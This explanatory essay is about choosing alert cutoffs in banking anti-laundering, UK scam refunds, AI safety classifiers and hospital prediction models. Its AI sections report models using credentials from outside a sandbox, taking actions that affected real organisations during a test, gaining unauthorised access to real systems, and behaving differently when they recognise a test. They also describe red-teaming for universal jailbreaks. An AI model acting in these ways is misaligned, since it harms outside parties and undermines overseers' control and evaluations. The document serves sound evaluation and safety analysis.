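A yield of 50% implies that the bank places a very low value on a report. Reviewing an alert is worthwhile when the chance that it leads to a report, multiplied by the report's value, exceeds the cost of the review. A bank that stops reviewing alerts once that chance falls to one in two therefore acts as if a report were worth less than the cost of two reviews. Few people outside the bank would accept that value, since a report can start a criminal investigation.

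In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to review more alerts. In the same memo, he described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests and kept the caps. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped the tests because they had revealed a problem it was failing to address.

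Other checks also failed. The OCC had recommended an independent review of the software, but the employee who managed it wrote the review himself. He asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that by signing he was "not making any representation" that he had validated anything. In 2013, staff drafted a presentation for the chief executive that mentioned the caps, but the chief compliance officer removed those references. The bank began to fix the problem only in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led the bank's chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

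A consultant then sampled 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the caps. For 26 of them, or 38%, the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity. The same was true of 21 of 97 accounts that fell below the cap on the scoring tool.

The bank also re-examined old transactions, and its reviews of the caps and queries led to 1,528 late reports covering more than $318 million. The caps may not explain all of these, because the bank had also widened the coverage of some queries. But the reviews mostly covered six-month periods, while the caps had lasted at least five years, so the bank probably missed many more.

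### Gaps that a lower cutoff would not have closed

Another of the bank's rules suppressed new query alerts on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a report. A review of just three queries in 2013 estimated that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

The 90-day rule mutes alerts, like the eight-hour rule that hospitals use for sepsis alerts, but for much longer. It could hide even the account with the highest score in the bank, unlike the caps, which hid accounts whose scores were too low to make the list. Raising the caps would not have restored the muted alerts.

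Other transactions never received a score. Until July 2014, people without accounts could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches, and the monitoring software did not cover these transfers. In June 2013 the bank also found that staff had reviewed fewer than 100 of the more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, whose wire transfers had triggered alerts.

### The penalties

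In February 2018, FinCEN fined the bank $185 million and the OCC fined it $75 million. The bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a criminal case while the company meets certain conditions. Adding these figures together would overstate the total, because FinCEN required only $70 million to go directly to the Treasury and counted payments under the Justice Department's actions towards the rest of its penalty.

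FinCEN later imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

The penalties covered the caps and other violations, including about 5,000 cash transaction reports in which the bank named the wrong beneficiary. Still, the penalties gave other banks a financial reason to care about laundering that would otherwise cost them nothing.

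### The case against investigating everything

The bank's own reviews also support limiting alerts. Across all the failures it re-examined, 24,179 new alerts led to 2,121 late reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. Investigators therefore spent most of their time on activity that the bank did not need to report.

One in 11 is much lower than the 50% in the tests, at least partly because the tests sampled only alerts just below the caps. The 50% is good evidence that the caps were too low, but it doesn't show how far the bank should have raised them. If a report is worth 20 reviews, investigators should keep reviewing alerts until the yield falls to 5%.

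The scoring tool's yield may have fallen below that level. The consultant estimated that there would have been 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if the tool's cap had stayed at 1,000 alerts a month instead of being cut to 500. The higher cap would have allowed up to 16,500 more alerts, so the yield from those additional alerts could have been as low as 3.4%.

A report also records only a suspicion. Regulators punish banks for failing to report, so investigators may file reports in doubtful cases to protect themselves. The tests therefore measured the share of transactions that staff would have reported, which could be much higher than the share that involved a crime.

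The yield also does not reflect the size of each case. The bank's late reports on high-risk customers and a cash-handling service covered more than $2.3 million each on average, while those on Western Union transfers covered about $28,000. If harm rose in proportion to the money, one report from the first group would matter as much as 80 from the second. But the amount of money is a poorer guide to harm in laundering than in card fraud, because a small transfer can fund a terrorist attack.

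### What US authorities now ask for

US authorities have recently given more weight to the burden of unproductive work. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance on suspicious activity reports. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) states that the guidance was meant to help stop firms from spending resources on work that gives law enforcement no critical information.

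That 2026 document is a proposed rule, published in April, that would tell banks to direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. A one-page summary, FinCEN (2026), contrasts this with a "check-the-box" exercise. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take major action over how it ran the programme only for significant or systemic failures.

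In the proposal, FinCEN also considers harm to customers. Banks sometimes close the accounts of whole groups of people they consider risky, and FinCEN wants them to judge each customer individually instead. It warns that closing accounts too broadly can push people towards services outside the regulated system, where crime is harder to detect.

U.S. Bank's caps would probably still break the proposed rule. Examiners would ask whether a bank knows, or should know, that a lack of resources may stop its programme from working, and whether it has failed to act. U.S. Bank's managers had memos and five years of test results showing this. A bank that capped its alerts and never checked below the cutoff would leave less evidence of what it knew, so the outcome would depend largely on how strictly examiners interpreted "should know".

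In July 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed matching requirements for the banks it supervises. All of these programme rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

International bodies have made the opposite criticism of the United States. On 3 December 2026, Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing, and two other bodies had found the country's efforts falling short. Both criticisms could be right, since a bank can spend too much on low-risk customers while missing serious crime.

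### Making British banks share the loss

Fines make a bank pay for missed crime years later, and only if a regulator finds out. Britain has tried a more direct method for authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund code, and its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses that year, compared with 17% at firms outside it.

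Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sends the money and the firm that receives it each pay half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care. Neither exception applies if a customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to avoid.

This could change the cutoff for declining payments. If a sending bank counts only its own share of the loss, s, it declines a payment when p × s × L > (1 − p) × c, where p is the probability of fraud, L is the total loss if the payment is fraudulent, and c is the cost of a false decline. With a 2% risk and a £5 cost of a false decline, the bank declines when L is more than £245 / s. The table ignores the £100 deduction.

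| Losses counted | Share of the loss | Decline payments above |
|---|---|---|
| Bank outside the code, 2023 average | 17% | £1,441 |
| Bank in the code, 2023 average | 68% | £360 |
| Sending bank under the new rule, full refund | 50% | £490 |
| The victim's whole loss | 100% | £245 |

A bank outside the code now has reason to stop many payments that it would once have approved. A bank in the code has slightly less reason to stop payments than before, because the receiving firm pays half. Receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing, now have a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. But each firm still counts only half the loss when it decides alone. Declining a £300 payment with a 2% chance of being a scam costs £4.90, which is less than the expected loss of £6 but more than the sending bank's £3 share.

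### What happened in the first year

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of the payments in question. After allowing for seasonal patterns, it estimated that the value of scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

The Payment Systems Regulator reports a higher figure for refunds, with firms returning 88% of the money lost to reimbursable scams, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026 (PSR, 2026). This percentage excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, which Frontier Economics includes.

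Firms outside the old code described the largest changes. One said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then built new models and began holding riskier payments, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. Several firms had also moved from simple value limits to rules that combine the amount of the payment with the type of scam and the customer's risk.

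The firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand generally improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This pattern is consistent with the new liability having an effect, but firms with unusually high rates in one period often move closer to the average in the next anyway. The rule also covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

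There is little sign so far that making banks pay has made customers careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, though some firms told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Annual losses from scams involving international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already increasing before the rule. A bank that counts only compulsory refunds as losses would again count no loss from these scams.

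Frontier Economics estimated that preventing fraud and handling claims costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If slow-to-report scams fell as much as the others, and if the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the net result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Fraud might have grown without the rule, which would make the true benefit larger.

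### Harm that neither bank pays for

A refund moves the financial loss from the victim to the banks but does not undo the distress. Frontier Economics cites a survey of victims in which 85% reported lasting effects. Almost half trusted other people less, and 21% felt depressed or anxious. Suppose this distress is as bad as losing another £200. A £100 payment with a 2% chance of being a scam then has an expected harm of £6 instead of £2, and the bank should decline it.

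Declining or delaying a genuine payment can also harm the customer much more than the bank. A business may be unable to pay its staff, or a family may miss the deadline for buying a house. If the full harm of a false decline is £50, rather than the £5 the bank counts, the dividing line at a 2% risk rises from £245 to £2,450.

The British rule makes banks pay for missed scams but not for most of the harm from delays, so it could push their cutoffs too low. Firms told Frontier Economics they were asking more questions and freezing more payments, mostly for customers and payments they considered risky. One consumer group said account freezes indirectly harm people such as a woman with very limited mobility who relied on online banking. But some customers were grateful when a bank intervened, and the financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays.

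Firms did not provide comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. The estimates of net benefit therefore leave out the harm to honest customers, and nobody can yet tell whether banks are now stopping too many payments.

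## AI laboratories: filters on user traffic and comparisons with earlier models

An AI company may never learn that someone used its model's answer to plan an attack, whereas a bank eventually hears about most of the frauds it missed. The disasters the AI company most wants to prevent have not happened, so it has no past cases to count. AI companies therefore rely heavily on what they can observe, such as the scores a filter gives to ordinary conversations and how earlier models behaved in tests.

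### A cutoff from ordinary conversations

Anthropic filters conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are called Constitutional Classifiers because they learn from artificial conversations that illustrate a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the cutoffs for several versions of the filters so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT.

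This is a percentile rule, and it works without labels because hardly anyone in WildChat is trying to build a weapon. If P is the prevalence of harmful conversations,

flag rate = P × recall + (1 − P) × false positive rate.

When P is tiny, the first term is close to zero, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the filter flags 1,000 conversations out of a million. At most ten of those flagged can be harmful, so the false positive rate is between 0.099% and 0.1%. The approximation is worse for the million outputs in the example, where prevalence is 0.44%, the flag rate is 1%, and the false positive rate is 0.74%.

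For the same reason, the flag rate is almost useless for estimating how many harmful conversations the filter misses. The filter could flag 1,000 conversations whether it caught all ten harmful ones or none, and a program that flagged one conversation in a thousand at random would also meet the target.

Because WildChat is a fixed archive, this cutoff does not drift the way a rolling threshold does. Recomputing the cutoff for each new classifier corrects for shifts in the scores.

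The 0.1% target is harder to defend. Cunningham and colleagues give no estimate of harm for it. They say that an earlier system's refusal rate of 0.38% made it less practical to deploy, so the target probably reflects how many refusals the company thought its users would tolerate. Since at most ten in 1,000 flags are true cases, the target implies that a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would put the ratio far higher for real help with a nerve agent, and would accept more refusals to prevent such help.

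An average over all conversations also doesn't show whose requests are refused. One component of the new system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If a filter refused 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals were among the 1% of requests that concern chemistry or biology, it would refuse one in 20 requests on those subjects.

### A first stage set by what it must not miss

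The newer filters work in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate but more compute-intensive classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some computing time, so the researchers chose that stage's cutoff to limit missed harmful exchanges rather than false alarms. They set it low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier adversarial tests, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

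In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, and the full system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges sent on ended in a refusal.

The first stage's cutoff resembles the harm-based cutoff for sending a post to a human reviewer, which is low because a review does little damage. But nobody estimated the harm of a miss, and the second stage doesn't check what the first lets through. The harmful examples also came from attacks that testers had already thought of, so a cutoff that catches nearly all of those might catch far fewer attacks of a new kind.

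### Paying people to find the misses

To learn what its filters miss, Anthropic pays people to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions about weapons and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

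| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The second system refused about half as much live traffic as the first and had about half the rate of vulnerabilities. Moving the cutoff on the same classifier could not have improved both, so this is good evidence that the second classifier is better. Both systems had cutoffs set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused different shares of Claude's traffic, which shows that the flag rate on one set of conversations doesn't determine the rate on another.

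The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as easy to break as the rebuilt one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the two-stage system, they would have found one or none about half the time. These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, which overstates the evidence, since a tester may send hundreds of queries while working on one idea. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

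The denominator of each of these rates is the number of queries that paid testers happened to send, so none of the rates is a recall. Nobody knows how the testers' skill compares with that of real attackers. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic had already seen that filters can perform very differently against a fixed set of attacks than against people who adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to try a filtered model for a week. For five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions the filters were meant to block. By the end of the week four participants had, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a result that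 the refusal rate on ordinary traffic could not have predicted.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in a "shadow" deployment on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries.

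The size of that drop is doubtful. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals when Anthropic added the first filters, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase. When the researchers rebuilt the older design and set its cutoff on WildChat, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. The final system's 0.05% is about a third lower. Much of the rest of the reported drop could come from a different cutoff or from chance in the small sample.

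The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, including harmful ones, although Anthropic calls it a rate on harmless queries in its summary. The difference is probably small because harmful queries are rare, but someone would have to read a sample of the refusals to check.

### A wider margin for more capable models

Anthropic has adjusted its more recent filters at least in the direction that estimates of harm would suggest. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is open to the public and has stricter filters, while Mythos goes mainly to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos, the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work. A harmful request that gets past the filters does more damage when the model is more capable, so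 a harm-based cutoff should fall.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If so, the classifiers must have become better at ranking requests, because raising the old cutoff would have reduced blocks but increased misses. The drop in blocks alone doesn't show whether the classifiers improved or the cutoff was raised.

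When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. This makes a false block less harmful, which justifies a lower cutoff for blocking. For example, if missing a harmful request does 19 times as much harm as a false block, the cutoff is a 0.05 probability that the request is harmful. If the older model's answer halves the harm of a false block, the ratio rises to 38 and the cutoff falls to about 0.026.

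A filter can also fail in ways that changing the cutoff would not fix. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month "classifier gap" that it had not noticed earlier.

### Comparing a new model with the last one

A company deciding whether to release a model faces a similar choice. It can set a fixed limit on bad behaviour in tests, or check that the new model behaves no worse than the one already in use.

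In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be noise in any test of reasonable size, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably noise. With 1,000 scenarios per model, it would be 31 cases against 33, and confirming a difference that small would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

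How good the result looks depends on the comparison model. Mythos 5.2 behaves about as well as Opus 5.5 and more than twelve times better than Mythos 5. If a company required only that a new model be no worse than Mythos 5, it could have released one that left the sandbox in a third of scenarios and reported this as an improvement.

Mythos 5 was a poor standard for another reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber filters were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

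Even with a good reference model, the comparison doesn't show that 3.1% is acceptable. That depends on how often a model in real use has the opportunity to behave badly, and how much damage it does when it does so. The scenarios may prompt bad behavior much more often than ordinary work does, so the rate in use could be far lower. But a company that compared only the rates would miss a fourfold increase in total harm if a new model behaved badly at the same rate as the last one, handled twice as many tasks and did twice as much damage each time.

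Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites another Anthropic result, from an audit in which investigators examined the models' internal states. The investigators judged that the model took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

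The objection weakens any comparison between models that differ in their awareness of being tested. Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sandbox violations, since Opus 5.5 showed less of it than Mythos 5.2 in the audit and had almost the same violation rate. Still, a company comparing two models should use scenarios that neither can easily recognise as tests.

A series of comparisons can also drift, by the same process as the normalization of deviance at NASA. If the rate of bad behavior rises by 10% with each new model, every increase may look like measurement error, but after ten releases the rate is 2.6 times the original. Anthropic released three top models in the ten weeks from 1 September. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains of this kind of drift in Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons. He says that each model does slightly better than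 the one before, Anthropic judges that it is not yet over the next threshold, and nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. He nevertheless agrees with the decision for this model.

Anthropic judges a model only partly by comparing it with earlier ones. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests. Anthropic also checked it for specific weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in the earlier model, and found that several remained. The result of this second check does not depend on how many models came between the two.

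### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic also publishes an overall assessment of the danger from its models every few months. One argument in the August *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that Anthropic's models have severe hidden misalignment (goals or tendencies that conflict with what their developers intend). The company lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

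METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded, as their best guess, that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

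The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change.

If METR is right that the risk was low because the models' abilities were limited, comparing behaviour is the wrong test for the next release. A new model can behave as well as the last one and still be more dangerous because it is more capable. In September, before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Its 3.1% result in the sandbox is reassuring about how often it breaks out, but METR's reason for calling the July models low-risk applies less strongly to it.

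### Why companies compare models anyway

Comparison with an earlier model is still the easiest way to notice that something has gone wrong. About 750 scenarios per model give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%. A developer who sees such a rise can hold the release and look for the cause without first agreeing with anyone on an acceptable rate.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe directly is much harder. If a model completes n independent tasks without a catastrophe, evaluators can rule out only risks above roughly 3/n per task, with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million tasks, and even that risk could still be too high for a model that does a billion tasks. The tasks tested would also have to resemble the situations in which a catastrophe might occur.

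Even counting past incidents is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The search had left out some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious. The final count is probably reliable, but the number of known incidents had risen by a third within weeks.

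Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures of incidents like these, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty. Comparing each new model with the last might not have led to this change.

Outside reviewers have also disputed the company's absolute judgements, and a fixed threshold is little help when informed people can't tell whether a model has crossed it. METR (2026) originally found that Anthropic's February assessment did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

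Tests can also be too limited to measure everything a model can do. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance over earlier models. That comparison is useful, but an on-trend model can still be the first able to do something dangerous.

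### The EU's "similarly safe" models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, formally provides for comparing new models with earlier ones. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each serious risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under several conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

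A developer that meets these conditions can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code generally requires for that risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full assessment and been found to pose acceptable risks.

This rule is much better than "no worse than the last model". It requires somebody to judge the reference model acceptable on other grounds, and its condition on benchmark scores deals with the problem METR identified, because a more capable model can't qualify just by behaving well. Mythos 5.2 would presumably not qualify by comparison with Fable 5.1. The rule's weak point is its allowance for minor gains, which could add up if a developer changed the reference model with each release. Comparing every model with one that had the full assessment would prevent that.

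### What other companies have already released

Some companies also compare their models with their competitors'. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

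Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its most serious risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model's rating depended partly on what people could already do without it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

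The argument behind such clauses is sound, and it can be expressed in the cost formula. The benefit of blocking a harmful output is the harm it prevents. If four in five of the people the example filter stops could get the same help from another company's model, that benefit falls by 80%. The cost ratio then falls from 19 to 3.8, and the cutoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.21. The filter would block 3,000 outputs a day instead of 10,000 and let through another 700 harmful ones, most of which would cause no extra harm.

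This reasoning causes problems when several companies use it. Each can justify a weak filter by pointing to the others' weak filters, and if a harmful answer is available everywhere, no company counts it in its estimate of harm. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the other developer slows this down, but a company can meet that condition and still be careless if its competitor is very careless. An estimate of harm should therefore include the chance that competitors will respond by loosening their own filters.

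The argument also applies only to misuse. A person who wants instructions for a poison needs one source, so a second adds little. But if a company's own agent breaks into a hospital's computers, it does just as much damage whether or not another company's agent has broken into a bank's.

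## Using harm estimates and observed scores together

A harm estimate gives an operator a cutoff but not the number of cases it will flag. Observed scores give the number flagged at every cutoff but no reason to prefer one of them. An operator can use both, in this order:

1. Estimate a range for the cost ratio.
2. Turn the range into a range of cutoffs with the cost formula.
3. Read from recent scores how many cases each cutoff would flag and how many true cases it would miss.
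4. Compare the number flagged with what staff can handle.
5. Choose a cutoff, and record the cost ratio and the capacity limit behind it.
6. Keep reviewing samples of cases, including cases the system did not flag.

Suppose the operator of the example filter thinks a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false block, but finds any ratio from 5 to 50 plausible.

| Cost ratio | Cutoff | First day: blocked | First day: missed | Worse model: blocked | Worse model: missed |
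|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4,500 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

If the scores are calibrated, the operator can fill in this table without labels, because the scores of the outputs that pass add up to the expected number of misses. At a cutoff of 0.05 on the first day, the sum is 90,000 × 0.01 + 900,000 × 0.001 = 1,800 expected misses.

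The range leaves two options on the first day, blocking 3,000 outputs or 10,000. If the true ratio is 5, blocking 10,000 does 2,800 more units of harm, where one unit is the harm from one false block. If the ratio is 50, blocking 3,000 does 28,700 more units of harm. As with minimax regret, though, the comparison depends on the unit, and measured in missed harmful outputs, the two mistakes are almost the same size (560 and 574). The better reason to block 10,000 is that the operator's best estimate of the ratio is 19.

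At any ratio in the range, the filter should block every output scored 0.5 or above and pass every output scored 0.01 or below. The ratio changes the decision only for the 7,000 outputs scored 0.1, so reviewers should start with those.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, do something similar when the probability, rather than the ratio, is uncertain. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted, and many deteriorated during the search for a recipient. Offering a kidney out of order can save it but bypasses people higher on the waiting list. The researchers estimate the chance that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. They treat a needless bypass as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue, which gives a cutoff of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds.

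Each of two simple models recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval is on one side of that cutoff. If neither model recommends an action, or their recommendations conflict, the kidney goes to further review. The system settled 93.5% of 21,574 test cases without further review.

### The price of capacity

Now suppose staff have to process every block, and 200 people can each process 50 a day. On the first day, the cutoff of 0.05 produces exactly the 10,000 blocks they can handle. After the model gets worse, the same cutoff would produce 30,000. The operator can block only the 10,000 items with the highest scores, so the working cutoff rises to 0.5, which is also the cutoff a rolling top-1% rule would set.

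The operator who followed the steps above knows how much harm the limit adds, though. Blocking one more output scored 0.1 prevents 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 units of harm on average and causes 0.9, a net reduction of 1.0 unit, the harm of one false block. There are 20,000 such outputs, so the limit adds 20,000 units of harm a day, which is the entire difference between the rolling rule's total harm and the harm-based rule's.

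Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. On the first day, the shadow price of capacity was zero, because the next outputs in line scored 0.01 and blocking one would have done 0.8 units more harm than good. If half the staff had been ill that day, the shadow price would have been 1.0. With fewer than 60 people at work, the filter would have started passing outputs scored 0.5, and the shadow price would have been 9.0.

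To decide whether to hire, the operator needs to estimate the harm of a false block in money, which wasn't necessary for setting the cutoff. A worker who costs £200 a day and processes 50 blocks costs £4 per block, so hiring is worthwhile if a false block does more than £4 of harm. With a ratio of 50, the benefit of each extra block equals the harm of 4.1 false blocks, and the break-even point falls to about £1. With a ratio of 5, extra capacity has no benefit. People can therefore agree on a cutoff but differ on the staffing budget because they use different ratios.

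Handling an output saves more if staff can recognise harmless outputs and release them. For an output scored 0.1, the saving is then the full 1.9 units, less the cost of the review.

Health economists make the same comparison. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* takes an existing model of a lung cancer drug's value, adds the limits a health service would face in providing the drug, and measures how much value those limits remove. The order matters because someone who starts with the limits never sees the unconstrained result.

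### Intensive-care alerts under two limits

Hospitals often want a minimum precision as well as a maximum number of alerts. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for comparing models under both limits. For each cost ratio in a range, it discards the cutoffs that break a limit and takes the least costly of the rest. It then calculates the share of the permitted range of results that this cutoff beats, and averages that share over the cost ratios. The measure runs from 0, for a model that can do no better than never raising an alert, to 1, for the best possible model.

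The researchers tried it on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-IV and eICU. More than 140 models used data from each patient's first 48 hours to predict death later in the hospital stay. The researchers chose a model and its cutoffs on one group of patients and measured the cost on another. In the table, a cost of 1 means a wrong prediction for every patient.

| | Lenient limits | Strict limits |
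|---|---|---|
| Minimum precision | 15% | 50% |
| Maximum share of patients flagged | 50% | 10% |
| Cost ratio | 6 to 9 | 20 to 40 |
| MIMIC-IV: chosen by partial VOROS | 0.261 | 0.538 |
| MIMIC-IV: chosen by recall within the limits | 0.302 | 0.538 |
| MIMIC-IV: chosen by cost, ignoring the limits | 0.261 | 0.640 |
| eICU: chosen by partial VOROS | 0.319 | 0.707 |
| eICU: chosen by recall within the limits | 0.336 | 0.707 |
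| eICU: chosen by cost, ignoring the limits | 0.319 | 0.772 |

No method beat Partial VOROS, but a simpler one tied with it every time. When limits were lenient, a method that considered only costs did as well, and when they were strict, so did one that considered only the limits. Partial VOROS is still useful to a hospital that doesn't know in advance which situation it is in.

Models that met a limit on past data did not always meet it on new patients. On eICU, some of the chosen models fell short, including one with a precision of 44% where the limit was 50%. Ratigan and colleagues suggest setting limits slightly stricter than necessary.

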